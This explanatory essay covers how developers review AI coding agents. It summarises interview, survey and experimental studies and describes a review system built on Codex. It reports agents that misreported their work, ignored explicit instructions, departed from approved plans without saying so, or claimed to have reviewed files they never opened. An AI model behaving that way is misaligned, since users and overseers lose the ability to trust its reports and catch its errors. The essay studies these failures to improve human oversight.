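
One developer shipped a feature in the programming language Go after learning it for less than a month. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

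Reviewing the plan instead of the code is the shortcut that saves the most reading, because a plan is much shorter than the resulting code. One developer had begun writing detailed specifications so that the model could "blindly follow" them and get the right result. Another said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between.

Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers relied heavily on the plan, citing five of the 17 as examples, but the interviews leave some doubt about how heavily. The developer they quote at most length also said that what matters is "the end: what did you do?", which suggests someone who skips the intermediate steps but does look at the result. The researchers count the effort developers put into plans as further evidence, but a developer who later reads all the code has just as much reason to plan carefully. At least one of these developers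 did read and approve every line. The interviews make it likely that some experienced developers rely on plans in this way, but they can't show how many errors get through as a result.

### Departures from a sound plan

Suppose Ana's assistant proposes a sound plan to upload the receipt, book the visit, unlock the door at 10:00 and lock it afterwards. Ana approves it, but the upload fails because the photo is too large. The assistant books the visit anyway and reports that everything is arranged.

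The plan was sound, and every sentence of its explanation may have been true. Ana wouldn't find the problem by rereading both, because it arose after she approved them. A list of assumptions or a solver's report on the plan wouldn't help her either. She needs evidence of what happened, such as a message from the manufacturer confirming that it has the receipt.

Users of agents often complain about this kind of failure. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or language models, from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out posts about agents that had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. Four of the 23 categories are especially relevant here:

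| Complaint | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| The agent departed from the plan or the expected procedure | 11.5% |
| The agent misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| The agent proposed an unsuitable plan | 1.8% |

In one post about misreporting, the agent claimed to have updated 15 files. The user later found that it had left one of them unchanged, so the program never used the new function.

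Complaints about departures outnumber complaints about plans by more than six to one, but departures aren't necessarily six times as common, because a developer who spots a bad plan can correct it before it does any harm and then has little reason to post about it. The percentages are also shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often an agent misreports its work per task. Controlled tests, such as the one in which agents claimed to have reviewed files they had never opened, are better suited to measuring that.

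Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, either. Of the complaints, 0.5 percent were about agents that stuck to a plan after circumstances had changed. If the manufacturer's website is down, Ana probably wants the assistant to telephone instead, but she needs to know that it did.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read descriptions of five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Users expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Misreported actions were among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice.

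These ratings measure what people expect to notice, not what they catch. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, but this comparison is biased because someone who has believed every false report from an agent will answer that they have never received one.

Many users had changed their habits after a failure. Those who complained that the agent had misreported its work tended to start checking it by hand. One user now always looks at the lines the agent has changed instead of "trusting the agent's summary". This is safer because a summary can be wrong even when it is detailed, as with the record of the pizza order.

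### Code that passed its checks

Developers who review the work itself can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another, and failed visibly in the third.

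Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their solution had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions, and the checks did not detect the silent defects. Participants saw no plan, so the experiment tests how well people review finished code and how far they rely on passing tests.

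In one task, the program had to add up what each member of an organisation owed, subtracting any refunds. The version with the silent defect ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would have, because the total should have been zero.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39 percent. The share ranged from 8 percent for the hardest defect to 75 percent for the refund defect. People readily recognised the visible failures, but this was hardly a test of vigilance, because each failed check came with a comment that named the problem and nobody could move on until the checks passed.

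After 34 of the 43 silent defects that remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had done more than the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got before it went wrong:

| How the review fell short | Silent defects left |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The person checked further, but only in general terms | 23 |
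| The person tested for a specific problem that the code didn't have | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" the code. More than half of the remaining defects belong in this row, so telling people to check more would probably achieve little unless they knew what to check. Fok and Weld's theory covers part of this, since a test with a refund takes only seconds, but someone still has to think of testing a refund. Ana has the same difficulty with the receipt.

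The experiment's published results don't include how often people flagged correct programs as faulty, so they can't show how well people told faulty code from correct code.

#### Signs of a good review

The researchers recorded gaze, heart rate, typing and cursor movements, partly to test whether a computer could detect that someone had stopped reviewing properly. Most of these measures were of little use.

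Gaze was an inconsistent sign of whether people fixed a silent defect. Their eyes came to rest an average of 147 times a minute when they fixed one and 167 times when they didn't, but the difference was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

Time was a better indicator of whether people fixed the silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the longer figure includes the time spent making the repair. They also went without typing for 62 percent of the time in the successful tasks and 43 percent in the others, and may have been reading and thinking during those pauses. Typing speed and cursor movement were unrelated to success, so measuring how busy reviewers look would be a poor way to judge them.

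Participants' confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better indicator, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they had fixed it and 3.49 when they hadn't. They gave these ratings after the task, however, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

#### Experience with programming and experience with agents

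Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the trend was significant (p = 0.041). Beginners weren't correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, delegating work every day doesn't teach people to review it, and the developer who shipped code in an unfamiliar language took a bigger risk than seven years of programming would suggest.

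Participants improved during the experiment. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks, and 18 of 35 after learning which of their earlier solutions had been wrong. They checked beyond the requirements about equally often in both rounds, but in the second round their checks exposed the defect more often (20 cases, up from 15) and they recognised it more often (19, up from 11). One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". Some of the gain may come from practice with the tasks and the interface.

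### A system that asks before the plan runs and checks afterwards

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe a system for reviewing both the plan and the departures from it. It sorts the code, or the record of the agent's actions, into separate activities, and links each one to the original lines or messages. The researchers connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had it prompt three kinds of review:

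- Before a plan runs, Codex checks whether the plan leaves open a choice that could change the result. If it does, Codex asks the user.
- After a tool has failed or the method has changed, Codex compares what it did with the plan and the original request.
- Before reporting, Codex checks whether the evidence supports its conclusion.

In every review, Codex has to look at evidence before recording an assessment. The record contains the assessment, the evidence for it, and whether any action is outstanding. For the two later reviews, a summary or a successful command isn't enough evidence.

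In a test of the first kind of review, Codex had to choose the best setting for a program that identifies certain cases. One setting was right 70 percent of the time and found all the cases. The other was right 80 percent of the time but found only a third of them. The plan didn't specify which mattered more. Without the review system, Codex chose the setting with the higher accuracy and mentioned its assumption in the final report. With the system, it asked the user first. (The user also chose accuracy.)

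In another test, Codex departed from the plan while comparing a new search method with saved results from an old one. The usual way of running the problems failed with a Windows error, so Codex ran them one after another instead. This changed how the program generated random numbers for each problem, so the new results were not directly comparable with the saved ones. Without the review system, Codex mentioned the fallback but reported that it had used the same configuration. With the system, it found the difference, corrected the code and ran the comparison again. The new method performed better both times, so the error hadn't reversed the conclusion, but nobody could have known that from the plan.

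In a third test, Codex ran four checks on a connection to an online service. All four passed, even though the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex only reported that the connection remained unverified when it ran with the review system.

These examples are encouraging, but there were only five, and Codex worked on each once with the system and once without. Sun and colleagues built every test around a known problem, so a reviewer that always reported a problem would also have done well. Codex also assessed its own work. Most importantly for users, the researchers didn't test whether people catch more errors with the system.

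They did measure false alarms when language models act as the reviewer. Three models read the records of 100 real coding sessions, of which 50 contained a decision that the user ought to know about. Each model read the sessions once as raw records and once in the organised form. The d′ values follow from the published percentages:

| Model and form of the record | Flagged when there was something to report | Flagged when there wasn't | d′ |
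|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw | 90% | 88% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, organised | 94% | 84% | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3, raw | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3, organised | 58% | 30% | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3, raw | 46% | 36% | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3, organised | 54% | 16% | 1.09 |

Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. All three did better with the organised record than with the raw one, where they were barely better than chance. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything with both.

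In a related test, the models had to name the decision that the user most needed to verify. Sun and colleagues examined the cases where the same three models failed when given the organised record, and found that the model had been given the relevant evidence every time. People had similar trouble in the programming experiment, where they overlooked a defect five times after their own test had exposed it.

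### Longer tasks and rarer errors

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made the results easier to review. The researchers suspect that this is also why the developers could manage without watching the agents work. As agents improve, people can give them more to do at once. The coding sessions that Sun and colleagues collected averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest had over 326,000.

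Few users would read a record of that length, and even models do worse with longer records. Given the raw records, the three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 percent of the shortest third of the sessions and 42 percent of the longest third. Long tasks thus make it more attractive to read a short plan instead of the record, but they also give the agent more opportunities to depart from the plan.

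Better agents should also make fewer mistakes. Between January 2025 and June 2026, complaints about disregarded instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of the failures in the Reddit posts, while the share about wasted time and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that people have responded by giving them larger tasks. Since these are shares of all complaints, one kind's share can also fall because another kind has become more frequent.

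The calculation for exam answers showed that rarer errors mean less false trust, but this holds only if people stay as watchful as before. Dissanayake and colleagues review older research on automation, which found that people monitor a machine less closely when it has been reliable. In their preliminary interviews, one user of AI tools described the same thing: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

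In their programming experiment, a single success may have had this effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between.

The hint is weak because only six people were in the second group and the tasks differed in difficulty. The counts are also inconsistent. According to another result in the same paper, people fixed 40 percent of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the two groups' counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the second group, the difference is no longer significant (p rises from 0.023 to about 0.14). Overall, people were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

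Errors were also common in this experiment, since the agent's first version was wrong in two out of three tasks. Researchers could test the effect of rare errors directly by giving two groups the same silent defects, mixed in with mostly correct programs for one group and mostly faulty programs for the other.

Some loss of vigilance would be reasonable. Suppose that a careful review takes five extra minutes, roughly the difference between the successful and unsuccessful reviews, and always exposes a silent defect. If one program in three has a defect, the developer spends 15 extra minutes to find each defect, but if only one in a hundred does, that rises to more than eight hours. That may still be worthwhile for software that handles payments, but is unlikely to be for a prototype the developer will throw away next week. Several of the interviewed developers checked prototypes less carefully.

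An automatic reviewer would save some of this time, but its warnings are also less useful when errors are rare. If 50 sessions in a thousand contained something the user ought to know, GLM-5.3 with the organised record, the best result in the table above, would flag 27 of them, along with 152 of the other 950. A developer would have to investigate six or seven warnings to find one real problem, and would get no warning about 23 of the 50.
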